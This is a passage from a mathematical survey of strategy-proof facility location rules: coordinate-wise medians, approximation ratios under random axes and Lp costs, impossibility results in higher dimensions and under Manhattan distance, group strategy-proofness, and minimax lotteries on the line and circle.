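Breaking ties differently or adding fixed votes would not help. Every unanimous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule in the plane takes a median with fixed votes in each coordinate, by a theorem described below. For any such rule, there is a small square whose range in each coordinate contains no fixed vote. When all the peaks are in this square, the rule picks the a-th smallest x-coordinate and the b-th smallest y-coordinate, for some a and b.

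It then takes a agents to hold the facility at the left edge of the square and n + 1 − a to hold it at the right edge. It takes b agents to hold it at the bottom and n + 1 − b to hold it at the top.

Suppose a + b ≤ n. Put a agents at the top left corner and the rest, who number at least b, at the bottom right corner. The first group holds the facility at the left edge and the second holds it at the bottom edge, so it goes to the bottom left corner. That corner is not on the diagonal between the two groups, so the outcome is inefficient. Efficiency therefore requires a + b ≥ n + 1. The same reasoning for the other three corners gives

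- top right: (n + 1 − a) + (n + 1 − b) ≥ n + 1, so a + b ≤ n + 1;
- top left: a + (n + 1 − b) ≥ n + 1, so a ≥ b;
- bottom right: (n + 1 − a) + b ≥ n + 1, so b ≥ a.

Together these conditions give a = b = (n + 1)/2, which is a whole number only if n is odd.

The calculation also eliminates the fixed votes. If j of the n − 1 fixed votes in the x-coordinate lie to the left of the square, the quota is a = n − j. Any fixed vote at a finite position would make the quota differ between squares, but efficiency requires it to be (n + 1)/2 everywhere. Half of the fixed votes must therefore be infinitely far to the left and half infinitely far to the right, where they cancel and leave the plain coordinate-wise median.

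An even-numbered group can keep efficiency by giving up anonymity. If one of four agents has two votes in each coordinate, there are five votes, and any two majorities of votes share an agent, so the earlier proof of efficiency still works. With only two agents, the agent with two votes would be a dictator.

### Which rules are possible

Border and Jordan published the first of the main theorems in 1983. Their agents may care more about one coordinate than another. An agent with peak p values location x at

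−a₁(x₁ − p₁)² − … − aₘ(xₘ − pₘ)²,

where the weights aⱼ are positive and may differ between agents, and the axes are the same for everyone. Every strategy-proof and unanimous rule for these preferences uses only the peaks and applies a separate strategy-proof and unanimous rule to each coordinate. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions and assumes neither anonymity nor continuity. Border and Jordan extend it to all single-peaked preferences that are *separable*, meaning that an agent's ranking of the values of one coordinate does not depend on the others.

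More rules are strategy-proof under distance preferences, where all the weights are equal. For example, a median along tilted axes is strategy-proof in this case, but Border and Jordan's theorem excludes it when agents may weight the original axes differently.

In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, Kim and Roush (1984) proved that, for distance preferences in the plane, every continuous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule takes a generalised median of each coordinate in some coordinate system. Goel and Hann-Caruthers's statement of the theorem uses n + 1 fixed votes, whose coordinates may be infinite. A majority vote between two fixed points is also anonymous and strategy-proof, but continuity excludes it because the facility jumps from one point to the other.

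In Kim and Roush's theorem, unanimity can replace continuity as an assumption. Hans Peters, Hans van der Stel and Ton Storcken proved in *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes* (1993) that a strategy-proof rule in the plane is continuous exactly when the set of its possible outcomes is convex. A unanimous rule can choose any point in the plane, so this set is convex and the rule is continuous. Unanimity also makes two of the fixed votes cancel, leaving n − 1.

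As Goel and Hann-Caruthers report, Peters, van der Stel and Storcken showed in *Pareto Optimality, Anonymity, and Strategy-Proofness in Location Problems* (1992) that, for odd n, a rule is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if it is a coordinate-wise median without fixed votes. Their *Generalized median solutions, strategy-proofness and strictly convex norms* (1993) adds that no such rule exists for even n. Kim and Roush found that such rules cannot be efficient in three or more dimensions.

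### The choice of axes

Straight-line distance has no preferred direction, so the designer may choose any pair of perpendicular axes, but the choice affects the outcome. Suppose three agents have peaks (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the usual axes, the facility goes to (0, 0). If the designer turns the axes by 45 degrees, it goes to (½, ½). This reduces the second and third agents' distance from 1 to 0.71 but increases the first agent's from 0 to 0.71.

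The axes must be perpendicular, because otherwise an agent may gain by making one coordinate worse. Suppose a rule takes the medians of y and of x − y, which are coordinates along a horizontal and a diagonal axis. With peaks (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the median of y is 1 and the median of x − y is 0, so the facility goes to (1, 1). If the first agent reports (−1, 0), the median of x − y falls to −1 and the facility moves to (0, 1). The agent's distance to the facility falls from 1.41 to 1.

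The designer must also choose the axes without looking at the reports. By the 1992 theorem, agents could manipulate a rule that picks whichever axes give the lowest total distance to the reported peaks, because that rule is not a median along any single pair of axes. It would still be anonymous and, for odd n, efficient.

A designer who knows how the peaks are distributed can still use that knowledge to choose the axes. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite work by Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi showing that, for some natural distributions, rotating the axes lowers the expected sum of squared distances.

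### The loss in total distance

The coordinate-wise median minimises the total of the agents' horizontal and vertical distances, because each coordinate's median minimises its own part. For any single agent, the horizontal and vertical distances add up to at least the straight-line distance and at most √2 times it. If m is the coordinate-wise median and y the geometric median, then

total distance from m
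≤ total horizontal and vertical distance from m
≤ total horizontal and vertical distance from y
≤ √2 · total distance from y.

The approximation ratio is therefore at most √2, or about 1.414. Meir proved the general bound of √d in d dimensions.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers found the exact ratio for every odd number of agents:

√2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1).

In the worst case, the total distance from the coordinate-wise median to the agents' peaks is 1.118 times the minimum for three agents, 1.25 times for seven and 1.381 times for 41. For seven agents, the worst case has three peaks at (4, 0), one at (−4, 0) and three at (0, 3). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), where the total distance is 4 · 4 + 3 · 3 = 25. The geometric median is (0, 3), where four peaks are each 5 away and the total is 20.

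To show that this is the worst case, Goel and Hann-Caruthers start from an arbitrary list of peaks and move them towards the geometric median as long as the coordinate-wise median does not change. Moving a peak by ε lowers the optimal total by ε and the rule's total by at most ε, so the ratio never falls. Further moves of this kind lead to an arrangement like the one with seven agents.

For even n, taking the smaller middle value in each coordinate has a ratio of exactly √2. Two agents at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are enough to reach it.

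For any odd n, no deterministic, anonymous and strategy-proof rule has a lower ratio than the coordinate-wise median. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove this by shifting and reflecting the worst case until any fixed votes no longer lower the ratio. The small square from the quota calculation gives a shorter proof that the ratio must approach √2 in large groups. Let n = 2k + 1. The quotas for the left and right edges, a and n + 1 − a, add up to 2k + 2, so one of them is at most k + 1, and k + 1 agents can hold the facility at that edge. The same is true of the top or bottom edge.

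Suppose one agent is at the corner where these two edges meet and k agents are at each neighbouring corner. Each of the two edges has k + 1 agents, so the facility goes to the corner with the single agent. If the square has sides of length 1, the total distance is 2k. From the centre of the square it would be (2k + 1)/√2, and the ratio of these totals approaches √2 as k grows.

These proofs assume anonymity, although later papers, such as *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, 2026), describe √2 as the tight ratio for deterministic rules in general. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (Walsh, 2020) shows, without assuming anonymity, that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can always minimise total distance. The ratio in Walsh's example is only slightly above 1.0005, so these results leave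 open whether a rule that treats agents unequally could achieve a ratio below √2.

### Random axes

Meir suggested choosing the axes at random, as did Goel and Hann-Caruthers. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, proved that this lowers the ratio to exactly 4/π, or about 1.273. The rule draws a direction uniformly, independently of the reports, and takes the coordinate-wise median along that direction and the one perpendicular to it. It is universally truthful because the coordinate-wise median is strategy-proof for any fixed pair of perpendicular axes.

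The proof of the upper bound changes one step of the argument for √2. If an agent is at distance 1, in a direction at angle θ to the horizontal axis, the horizontal and vertical distances add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This sum is 1 along an axis and √2 halfway between the axes. Its average over all directions is 4/π, which replaces √2 in the last inequality.

For the lower bound, Barak puts k agents at (1, 0), k at (0, 1) and one at (−M, −M), with M large and k = M². For almost every direction of the axes, the distant agent is on the same side of both clusters in each coordinate. The median in each coordinate is then that of the cluster nearer to the distant agent, which is a different cluster for each coordinate. The facility is therefore at the right-angled corner of a triangle whose hypotenuse joins the clusters. Averaged over these directions, the other two sides add up to 4/π times the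 hypotenuse. Building at either cluster would give almost the lowest total distance, since the distant agent's distance is negligible beside the combined distance of k agents.

Replacing the lottery by its average gives the *projection median*, which places the facility at the average of its positions over all directions. Its ratio is also 4/π. Because it is deterministic and anonymous and its ratio is below √2, it cannot be strategy-proof. Barak also shows this separately.

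Many other lotteries, including random dictatorship, place the facility only at reported peaks. Barak proves that no such lottery has a ratio below 4/π in the plane, whether or not it is strategy-proof. Suppose twelve agents are at the hours of a clock face of radius 1. The total distance from the centre is 12, while from any agent's peak it is about 15.19, or 1.266 times as much. As the number of evenly spaced agents grows, the ratio rises towards 4/π.

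Fixed votes can lower the total distance if the planner has a good forecast of the best location. Barak describes a rule by Agrawal and colleagues that adds cn fixed votes at the forecast location, for some c between 0 and 1, before taking the coordinate-wise median. Its ratio is at most √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) if the forecast is perfect and √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c) however wrong the forecast is. With c = ½, these bounds are 1.054 and 3.162. No deterministic, anonymous and strategy-proof rule offers a better trade-off between the two bounds, but choosing the axes at random can improve both. With c = 0.1, this lowers the bound for a perfect forecast from 1.292 to 1.273 and the bound for an arbitrary one from 1.579 to 1.556.

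### Total distance in higher dimensions

The coordinate-wise median is strategy-proof in any number of dimensions, by the same proof as in the plane. Meir's bound on its ratio, √d, grows without limit as the dimension d increases, and many researchers believed that the ratio did too, according to Hastings (2026) in *Strategic Facility Location with p-Norm Social Costs*. Gravin and Jia showed in 2025 that the ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.547. Barak reports that it comes close to this value when d is large.

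With random axes, the bound in three dimensions is 1.5, because a displacement of length 1 has an average absolute coordinate of ½ along each of the three axes. In high dimensions, the same averaging gives a bound that grows like √d, so the best known bound is 1.547, which holds for any fixed axes. Barak shows that the ratio is at least √2 minus a term of order 1/√d, and conjectures that it never exceeds √2.

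For lotteries over reported peaks only, the lower bound also approaches √2. In many dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius 1 almost always lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so they are about √2 apart, while each is 1 from the centre.

### Other ways of combining the distances

A planner may want to give more weight to the agents who are farthest away. A common way to do this is to replace the total distance by the *Lₚ norm* of the agents' distances d₁, …, dₙ,

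(d₁ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

For p = 1 this cost is the total distance, and as p grows it approaches the greatest distance. Distances of 1 and 1 have the same total as distances of 0 and 2, but for p = 2 their costs are √2 and 2. Each agent still cares only about their own straight-line distance, so the same rules remain strategy-proof.

In June 2026, Chan, Lin and Wang (*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost*) and Hastings independently showed that the ratio of the coordinate-wise median is √2 for p up to 2 and 2^(1 − 1/p) for larger p, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers had conjectured.

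For p ≥ 2, no deterministic strategy-proof rule does better, even if it treats agents unequally. Suppose two agents report different peaks and the rule puts the facility at x. If x is not agent 1's peak, change agent 2's peak to x. The facility must stay at x, because otherwise agent 2 could move it there by reporting the old peak. In either case, the facility is now at one agent's peak and at distance D from the other's. The cost is D, while the cost at the midpoint between the peaks would be 2^(1/p) · D/2. The ratio of these costs is 2^(1 − 1/p).

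Random axes lower the ratio only for p below 2. Chan, Lin and Wang proved upper and lower bounds that differ slightly between p = 1 and p = 2. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, closed the gap in September by proving that the lower bound is exact:

(2^(2 − 1/p)/π) · ∫ (cosᵖ θ + sinᵖ θ)^(1/p) dθ, with θ running from 0 to π/2.

For larger p, Chan, Lin and Wang recommend a different lottery. With probability ½ the facility is placed at the average of all reported peaks, and otherwise at one reported peak chosen uniformly at random. An agent who reports a point ε away from its peak moves the average by ε/n, so it gains at most ε/(2n) in expectation. But the facility is placed at the agent's own report with probability 1/(2n), so the misreport also causes an expected loss of ε/(2n), which is at least as large as the gain. The rule is therefore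 strategy-proof in expectation, but not universally truthful.

The following table compares the three rules for large groups in the plane. The values for the average-or-random-agent lottery are upper bounds.

| Rule | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, fixed axes | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.682 |
| Coordinate-wise median, random axes | 1.273 | 1.353 | 1.414 | 1.682 |
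| Average or random agent | 2.000 | 1.424 | 1.207 | 1.548 |

The average-or-random-agent lottery has the better guarantee when p is about 1.6 or higher. Nobody has shown that either lottery is the best possible. *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (2026) reports that general lower bounds for randomised rules in this setting are still unknown for every finite p, including p = 1, the total distance.

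## Three or more dimensions, other distances and richer preferences

With an odd number of agents, the coordinate-wise median is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof in the plane. In three dimensions it is still anonymous and strategy-proof but no longer efficient, because it can choose a location when another would be better for every agent. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives an example in which three agents have peaks (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In each coordinate two of the three reports are 0, so the facility goes to (0, 0, 0), at distance 1 from every peak. The centre of the triangle between the peaks, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is only about 0.82 from each.

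Efficiency in the plane depends on any two majorities sharing a member. Here, the majorities that keep the facility at 0 are agents 2 and 3 in the first coordinate, agents 1 and 3 in the second, and agents 1 and 2 in the third, so no agent belongs to all three.

### Three winning coalitions

A similar problem affects every rule that applies a generalised median rule to each coordinate, unless it is a dictatorship. For such a rule in three dimensions, we can choose a small cube whose range in each coordinate contains none of the rule's constants. A coalition *wins* at a face of the cube if it can keep the facility there, whatever the others report from inside the cube. Because no constants lie in these ranges, for any coalition and any face, either the coalition wins there or the remaining agents win at the opposite face.

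Suppose the cube runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, and coalitions A, B and C win at the faces x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0, respectively. If the members of A have x-coordinate 0 and everyone else has x-coordinate 1, and the same holds for B with y and C with z, the facility goes to (0, 0, 0).

If nobody belongs to all three coalitions, every agent has at least one coordinate equal to 1. Moving the facility to (ε, ε, ε) changes the squared distance of an agent with k such coordinates by 3ε² − 2kε, which is negative for small ε. Everyone gains, so the rule is inefficient. Under an efficient rule, any three coalitions that win at faces meeting in a corner must therefore share a member. This leaves only a dictator:

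1. The same coalitions win at every face. If A won at one face but not at a neighbouring one, the agents outside A would win at the face opposite that neighbour. This face also touches the first, but the two coalitions have no common member.
2. If A and B win, so does the coalition of their common members. Otherwise everybody outside that coalition would win, and no agent would belong to all three.
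3. The smallest winning coalition has one member. If it had more, pick one of them, i. Either i wins alone, or all the other agents win together. In the second case, step 2 implies that the coalition would still win without i. Either way there would be a smaller winning coalition.

Moving the cube along one axis does not affect the rules for the other two coordinates, so the same agent dictates in every such cube, and hence everywhere. In more than three dimensions, the same argument applies to any three coordinates.

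In the plane, only two edges meet at a corner, so only two winning coalitions have to share a member. Three majorities of (n + 1)/2 agents are certain to share a member only if 3(n + 1)/2 > 2n, which is false for three or more agents.

### Rules that do not treat coordinates separately

A 1992 theorem by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken agrees with this. For straight-line distance in three or more dimensions, no deterministic rule for two or more agents is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof. The theorem does not assume that the rule is continuous or treats coordinates separately, so it covers rules that the coalition argument does not. However, the coalition argument also covers rules that treat agents unequally. Neither covers rules that both treat agents unequally and mix the coordinates.

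Some strategy-proof rules mix the coordinates. *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton, 2012) describes a family of them for two agents, which Laffond found in 1980. The designer chooses a cone, places its tip at agent 2's peak, and builds the facility at the point of the cone nearest to agent 1's peak. Agent 1 cannot gain by lying, because its report does not move the cone. A cone is *self-dual* if it contains exactly those directions that make an angle of at most 90 degrees with every direction in it. If the chosen cone is self-dual, exchanging the agents does not change the outcome, so agent 2 cannot gain by lying either.

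In the plane, the only self-dual cone is a quarter of the plane, and its rule picks the larger of the two reports in each coordinate. In three dimensions there are others, such as a round cone with sides at 45 degrees to its vertical axis. With peaks (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), the rule for this cone puts the facility at (1, 0, 1). For any two peaks at the same height, it puts the facility above their midpoint by half the distance between them, which no coordinate-wise rule does. The rule is inefficient, since both agents prefer the midpoint.

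With three or more agents, mild conditions exclude such rules. Jia considers anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules under which the facility shifts by the same displacement as the peaks when all the peaks shift together. If no single agent can send the facility arbitrarily far away, the rule also has a fixed set of perpendicular axes and, on each axis, selects the reported coordinate of a fixed rank, such as the second-smallest. The coalition argument then shows that the rule is inefficient in three or more dimensions.

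Although the coordinate-wise median is inefficient in three or more dimensions, Jia proves that no anonymous strategy-proof rule for three or more agents has a better worst-case ratio for total distance. A rule that treats agents unequally can do better when the group is small. With four agents, counting one agent's report twice gives a ratio of √2 (about 1.414), while every coordinate-wise median has a ratio of at least 1.488. This advantage disappears as the group grows.

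### Manhattan distance

The *Manhattan distance* between two points is the sum of their differences in each coordinate, like the distance travelled on a grid of streets. In any number of dimensions, the coordinate-wise median minimises the total Manhattan distance to the agents. It is efficient because a location that was better for some agent and worse for none would have a lower total. It is also anonymous and strategy-proof. With an even number of agents, always taking the smaller of the two middle values in each coordinate preserves these properties.

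In the example with three peaks, (0, 0, 0) is at Manhattan distance 1 from each agent, and the centre of the triangle is at distance 4/3. The coalition argument fails because moving to (ε, ε, ε) adds ε to an agent's distance for every coordinate that already matched the agent's peak. Under straight-line distance, such small errors add almost nothing.

The abstract of *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* nevertheless states that no rule for Manhattan distance is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof. Walsh defines all three properties in the usual way, so the statement is wrong. The body of the paper gives such rules for up to three agents and claims only that none exist for four or more. But it also proves that the coordinate-wise median minimises total Manhattan distance, so the median is efficient for any number of agents.

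The error is in the proof for four agents. Walsh shows that choosing the smallest x-coordinate and the second-smallest y-coordinate can be inefficient, then asserts that similar examples rule out all other pairs of ranks. But with four agents, choosing the second-smallest value in both coordinates minimises total distance, so no example can rule it out. Walsh also assumes that every strategy-proof rule treats the two street directions separately, although medians along axes at 45 degrees to the streets are also strategy-proof.

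### Which axes suit which distance

Straight-line and Manhattan distance both come from a *norm*, which gives every displacement a length. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020) showed in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting* that, for a given norm and choice of axes, the coordinate-wise median is strategy-proof exactly when setting one coordinate of a displacement to zero never increases its length.

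One of their examples can be read as a city in which all streets run diagonally and traffic on the northeast–southwest streets is twice as fast. From (0, 0), it takes one minute to reach either (2, 2) or (1, −1). Three agents have peaks (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2), and the designer uses east–west and north–south axes. The facility goes to (2, 0), a minute and a half from the first agent. If that agent reports (2, 2), the facility moves there and is one minute away. If the designer used axes along the streets instead, no agent could gain by lying.

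Gershkov and colleagues also study the distances (|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p now describes how an agent measures distance, not how a planner combines the agents' distances. When p = 2, which gives straight-line distance, any perpendicular axes work. For every other p ≥ 1, exactly two pairs of axes work in the plane, the standard pair and the pair at 45 degrees to it. Both pairs work for every p, so the designer need not know which p each agent uses.

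A norm is *strictly convex* if the midpoint between two different points at the same distance from the origin is always nearer to it. Straight-line distance has this property, but Manhattan distance does not, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint are all at distance 1. Gershkov and colleagues report a 1993 theorem by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken for strictly convex norms in the plane and an odd number of agents. Under these conditions, the anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rules are the medians along two axes that are orthogonal under the norm, meaning that starting on either axis and moving parallel to the other never brings one nearer to the origin. Every norm in the plane has at least two such pairs of axes.

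In three or more dimensions, whether such a rule exists depends on the norm. Suppose distance is Manhattan distance plus a tenth of straight-line distance, which is a strictly convex norm, and the number of agents, n, is odd and less than ten. Moving the facility away from the coordinate-wise median raises the total Manhattan distance by at least the Manhattan length of the move. The straight-line part of the total falls by at most n/10 times the straight-line length of the move, which is less than the move's Manhattan length. So the median minimises total distance and is efficient.

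Van der Stel (2000), in *Strategy-proofness, Pareto optimality and strictly convex norms*, drops the anonymity requirement in the plane. Some efficient and strategy-proof rules are then medians based on winning coalitions, like the rule that gives one agent two votes. The others ignore all but three agents and use a median that depends on how those agents' peaks are arranged.

### Protection against groups

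On a line or a tree, every strategy-proof onto rule is also group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can misreport so that all its members gain. In two or more dimensions, only dictatorships are both onto and group strategy-proof. Bordes and colleagues proved this for straight-line distance, and Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018) extended it to every strictly convex norm in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*.

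With two agents, the facility must lie on the segment between their peaks, because otherwise both could gain by reporting a point they both prefer. Suppose it is at agent 1's peak a, and agent 2's peak is at a different point b. If agent 2's peak moves to another point inside the circle centred at b that passes through a, the facility stays at a. Any other point on the new segment is inside the circle and therefore closer to b than a is, so if the facility moved there, agent 2 could have gained by reporting the new peak when its true peak was b. Repeating this with new circles moves agent 2's peak to any other point in the plane, so agent 1 gets a whatever agent 2 reports. On a line this fails, because these steps cannot move agent 2's peak to the other side of a.

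No other point b can play the same role for agent 2, because if the peaks were a and b, the facility would have to be at both. Now let agent 1 have another peak x, and choose a peak for agent 2 so that a is not on the segment between the two peaks. If the facility went to a point z other than x, agent 2 could move its peak to z without changing the outcome. But then agent 2 would get z whatever agent 1 reported, which is impossible. The facility therefore goes to x, and agent 1 is a dictator. If there is no such point a for agent 1, the facility always goes to agent 2's peak.

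With two agents, every efficient strategy-proof rule also prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together, so it too must be a dictatorship. Tang and colleagues extend their theorem to more than two agents by first considering cases where several agents report the same point.

Strict convexity matters here. Under Manhattan distance in the plane, which is not strictly convex, agent 1 can choose the x-coordinate and agent 2 the y-coordinate. Their distances from the facility then add up to the distance between their peaks, so no other location is better for both, and no group can gain by misreporting.

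Lotteries allow slightly more. Random dictatorship is not group strategy-proof. If three agents are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 3, each has an expected distance of 2, but if they all report the centre, the facility is only 1.73 from each of them. Tang and colleagues consider unanimous lotteries in which shifting every peak by the same displacement shifts the facility by that displacement too. If such a lottery is group strategy-proof, two fixed agents control it, and the facility is always on the segment between their peaks. One example picks each of the two peaks with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. Its expected total distance is at most n/2 times the minimum, and no lottery of this kind can guarantee less than n/2 − 1 times the minimum.

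### Preferences with tilted ellipses

Distance preferences are very restrictive in the plane, because each agent's curves of equally good locations must be circles. Border and Jordan also allow ellipses whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and each coordinate must then have its own rule. If tilted ellipses are allowed too, the only rules left are dictatorships.

Tilted ellipses arise when the coordinates interact. For example, x and y may be spending on a bridge and on the roads leading to it, both measured relative to agent 1's ideal budget, which is then (0, 0). Agent 1's cost might be x² + y² − 1.6xy, so overspending on the bridge is less bad if road spending matches it. If the other two peaks are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0), where agent 1's cost is 1. Reporting (1, 1) moves the outcome there and lowers the cost to 0.4.

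As Bordes and colleagues report, Border and Jordan proved that every strategy-proof onto rule is a dictatorship if agents may have any such quadratic preference. In the plane, adding ellipses tilted by 45 degrees to the axis-aligned ones is enough to force a dictatorship. Circles belong to both families, so on distance preferences the rule must treat x and y separately and also treat x + y and x − y separately.

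If one agent raises its reported x by t and lowers its reported y by t, its x + y stays the same. The facility's x + y then stays the same too, so the facility's x must rise by as much as its y falls. But the change in each of the facility's coordinates can depend only on the reports of that coordinate. Since the two changes are equal in size, the same change in a report always moves the facility by the same amount, wherever the reports are. An agent with any influence could therefore bring the facility to its peak by making a large enough change. Since the rule is strategy-proof, the facility must already be there. By unanimity, some agent has influence, and that agent is a dictator. The argument given for the circle then extends the dictatorship from distance preferences to the wider class.

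Zhou generalised this result in 1991 by weakening the requirement that the rule be onto. In *A characterization of strategy-proof social choice functions* (1994), Barberà and Jackson study all continuous, strictly quasi-concave preferences with a single best point. Strict quasi-concavity means that any location between two equally good ones is better than both. The curves of equally good locations may be ovals of many shapes, not only ellipses, and need not be symmetric around the best point.

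According to Gershkov and colleagues, the outcomes of a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule for these preferences cover at most one dimension. A group could, for instance, agree to build on one straight road across the plane. Along this road every agent's preferences are single-peaked, so choosing the median of their favourite points on the road is strategy-proof. But this rule can never choose a location off the road, even if everybody wants it.

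### Regions of other shapes

Suppose the facility must stay in a convex region that contains all the peaks. In the plane, the coordinate-wise median with an odd number of agents always stays in the region, because it lies in the convex hull of the peaks. In three dimensions, the median may fall outside the region.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* mentions covariance matrices as a case where this matters. Suppose three analysts estimate the variances of two quantities and their covariance, and report (½, 2, 1), (2, ½, 1) and (½, ½, ½). Each report is possible, but the medians are ½, ½ and 1, and two quantities with variances of ½ cannot have a covariance of 1.

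The shape of the region matters even in the plane if peaks may also lie outside it. Suppose the facility must be in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and two agents have their peak at (2, 2). An agent who cares mostly about x wants a point near (1, 0), while one who cares mostly about y wants a point near (0, 1). A rule that uses only the peaks ignores this difference. If the region is instead a square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, both agents want the corner (1, 1).

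Storcken, Peters and colleagues (1997), in *Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces*, show that for such preferences the set of outcomes of a strategy-proof rule must have this box-like form. Each coordinate has a closed set of possible values, which may have gaps, and the outcomes are all combinations of these values. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) study multidimensional single-peaked preferences on closed and bounded regions of other shapes. Tang and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the strategy-proof rules still behave like generalised medians.

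Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, prove that if the facility must be on the surface of a sphere, every strategy-proof and unanimous rule is a dictatorship. This answers a question that Chatterjee and colleagues raised in 2015. The circle theorem does not settle that question, because a rule may place the facility off a great circle even when all the peaks are on it.

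The theorem also holds for the surface of any other strictly convex body, if each agent wants the facility as far as possible in some direction. On a sphere, these preferences are the same as distance preferences. Chen and Wang fix all reports but one and look at the outcomes that the remaining agent can reach. With two agents, the reachable outcomes are either a single point or the whole surface.

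If the facility may also be inside the body, a fixed weighted average of the agents' favourite surface points is strategy-proof for these directional preferences. Each agent controls a fixed share of the average, and an honest report moves the facility as far in the agent's preferred direction as that share allows. Agents cannot exaggerate, as they can when reports are averaged on a line, because every report counts as a point on the surface.

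Protection against groups that lie together also depends on the region. Bordes and colleagues give an example where the possible locations are the four corners of a square and its centre. The rule chooses a point if everyone reports it and otherwise chooses the centre. The centre is at least the second-best location for every agent, and a group can move the facility to a corner only if all the agents report that corner. So no group can make all its members better off by lying, although nobody is a dictator. Bordes and colleagues describe which regions leave only dictatorships when groups can lie together as an open problem.

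## Minimising the greatest distance across the spaces

A planner siting a fire station wants to keep the greatest distance small. The spaces rank differently in difficulty under this objective than under total distance. Trees, where the median minimises total distance, become one of the hardest cases, while the circle becomes as easy as the line. Lotteries do better in the plane than on the line when there are two agents, but worse when there are many.

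### Deterministic rules

Building at any agent's peak makes the greatest distance at most twice the minimum possible. If the best location is within r of every agent, any two agents are at most 2r apart by the triangle inequality. A dictatorship therefore has an approximation ratio of at most 2 in every metric space.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed that no deterministic strategy-proof rule on a line has a ratio below 2, and the same is true on continuous networks and in Euclidean spaces. The two-peak argument given for the plane applies. If the facility is at neither peak, moving one peak to the facility's location does not move the facility. The facility is then at one peak and twice as far from the other as the midpoint is.

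So the best ratio for deterministic rules is the same in all of these spaces, and a dictatorship achieves it. Lotteries can achieve a better ratio in some spaces than in others.

### The line lottery

Procaccia and Tennenholtz's line lottery picks each of the two outermost reports with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. If the outermost peaks are L apart, the greatest distance is L/2 from the midpoint and L from either end. The expected greatest distance is therefore 3L/4, which is 3/2 times the optimum.

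Alon, Feldman and colleagues, in *Strategyproof Approximation of the Minimax on Networks*, explain why an agent does not gain by lying. If an agent pushes one end outwards by δ, that end moves δ farther from the agent's peak, which adds δ/4 to the agent's expected distance from the facility. The midpoint moves by δ/2, which reduces that expected distance by at most δ/4. If an agent at one end reports a point further inside, both that end and the midpoint move away from its peak.

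No strategy-proof lottery on the line has a ratio below 3/2. Suppose two agents have peaks 0 and 1. Their expected distances from the facility add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the agent at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If that agent's peak moves to 2, the facility's expected distance from 1 must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise an agent at 1 would gain by reporting 2. A facility at distance s from 1 is 1 + s from the farther of 0 and 2, so the expected greatest distance is at least 3/2, while placing the facility at the midpoint would give 1.

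The lower bounds for other spaces use the same step with larger groups of agents. When agents who share a peak report other locations, the facility's expected distance from that peak cannot fall, because they can change their reports one at a time and no single change can reduce it.

### The circle

Alon and colleagues combine two lotteries on the circle. If all the reports lie on one semicircle, they use the line lottery on the arc that contains them. Otherwise, they mark the point opposite each report, pick a gap between neighbouring marks with probability proportional to its length, and place the facility in the middle of that gap.

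On a clock face, an agent's distance from any location is six hours minus the distance from that location to the agent's mark. The farthest agent is therefore the one whose mark is nearest, and the best location is the middle of the longest gap. With peaks at 12:00, 5:00 and 6:30, the marks are at 6:00, 11:00 and 12:30:

| Gap between marks | Facility | Probability | Greatest distance in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
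| 12:30 to 6:00 | 3:15 | 11/24 | 3.25 |
| 6:00 to 11:00 | 8:30 | 10/24 | 3.5 |
| 11:00 to 12:30 | 11:45 | 3/24 | 5.25 |

The expected greatest distance is about 3.6 hours, compared with 3.25 at the best location. In general, let the longest gap be a fraction α of the circle. The lottery picks the best location with probability α, where the greatest distance is (1 − α)/2 of the circle. With probability 1 − α it picks a location where the greatest distance is at most half the circle. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + α, and α is at most 1/2 when no half of the circle contains all the reports.

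The gap lottery is equivalent to drawing a point uniformly at random and then moving it to the middle of its gap. A uniformly random point is three hours from every agent on average. Moving it to the middle has these effects on an agent:

- It helps if the gap contains the agent's peak.
- It hurts if the gap has the point opposite the agent's peak in its interior.
- It makes no difference on average in any other gap.

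An honest report puts a mark opposite the agent's peak, which prevents the harm. A lie may remove that mark and may also split the gap around the peak, which reduces the benefit. So an agent does not gain by lying as long as the reports do not all fit on one half of the circle.

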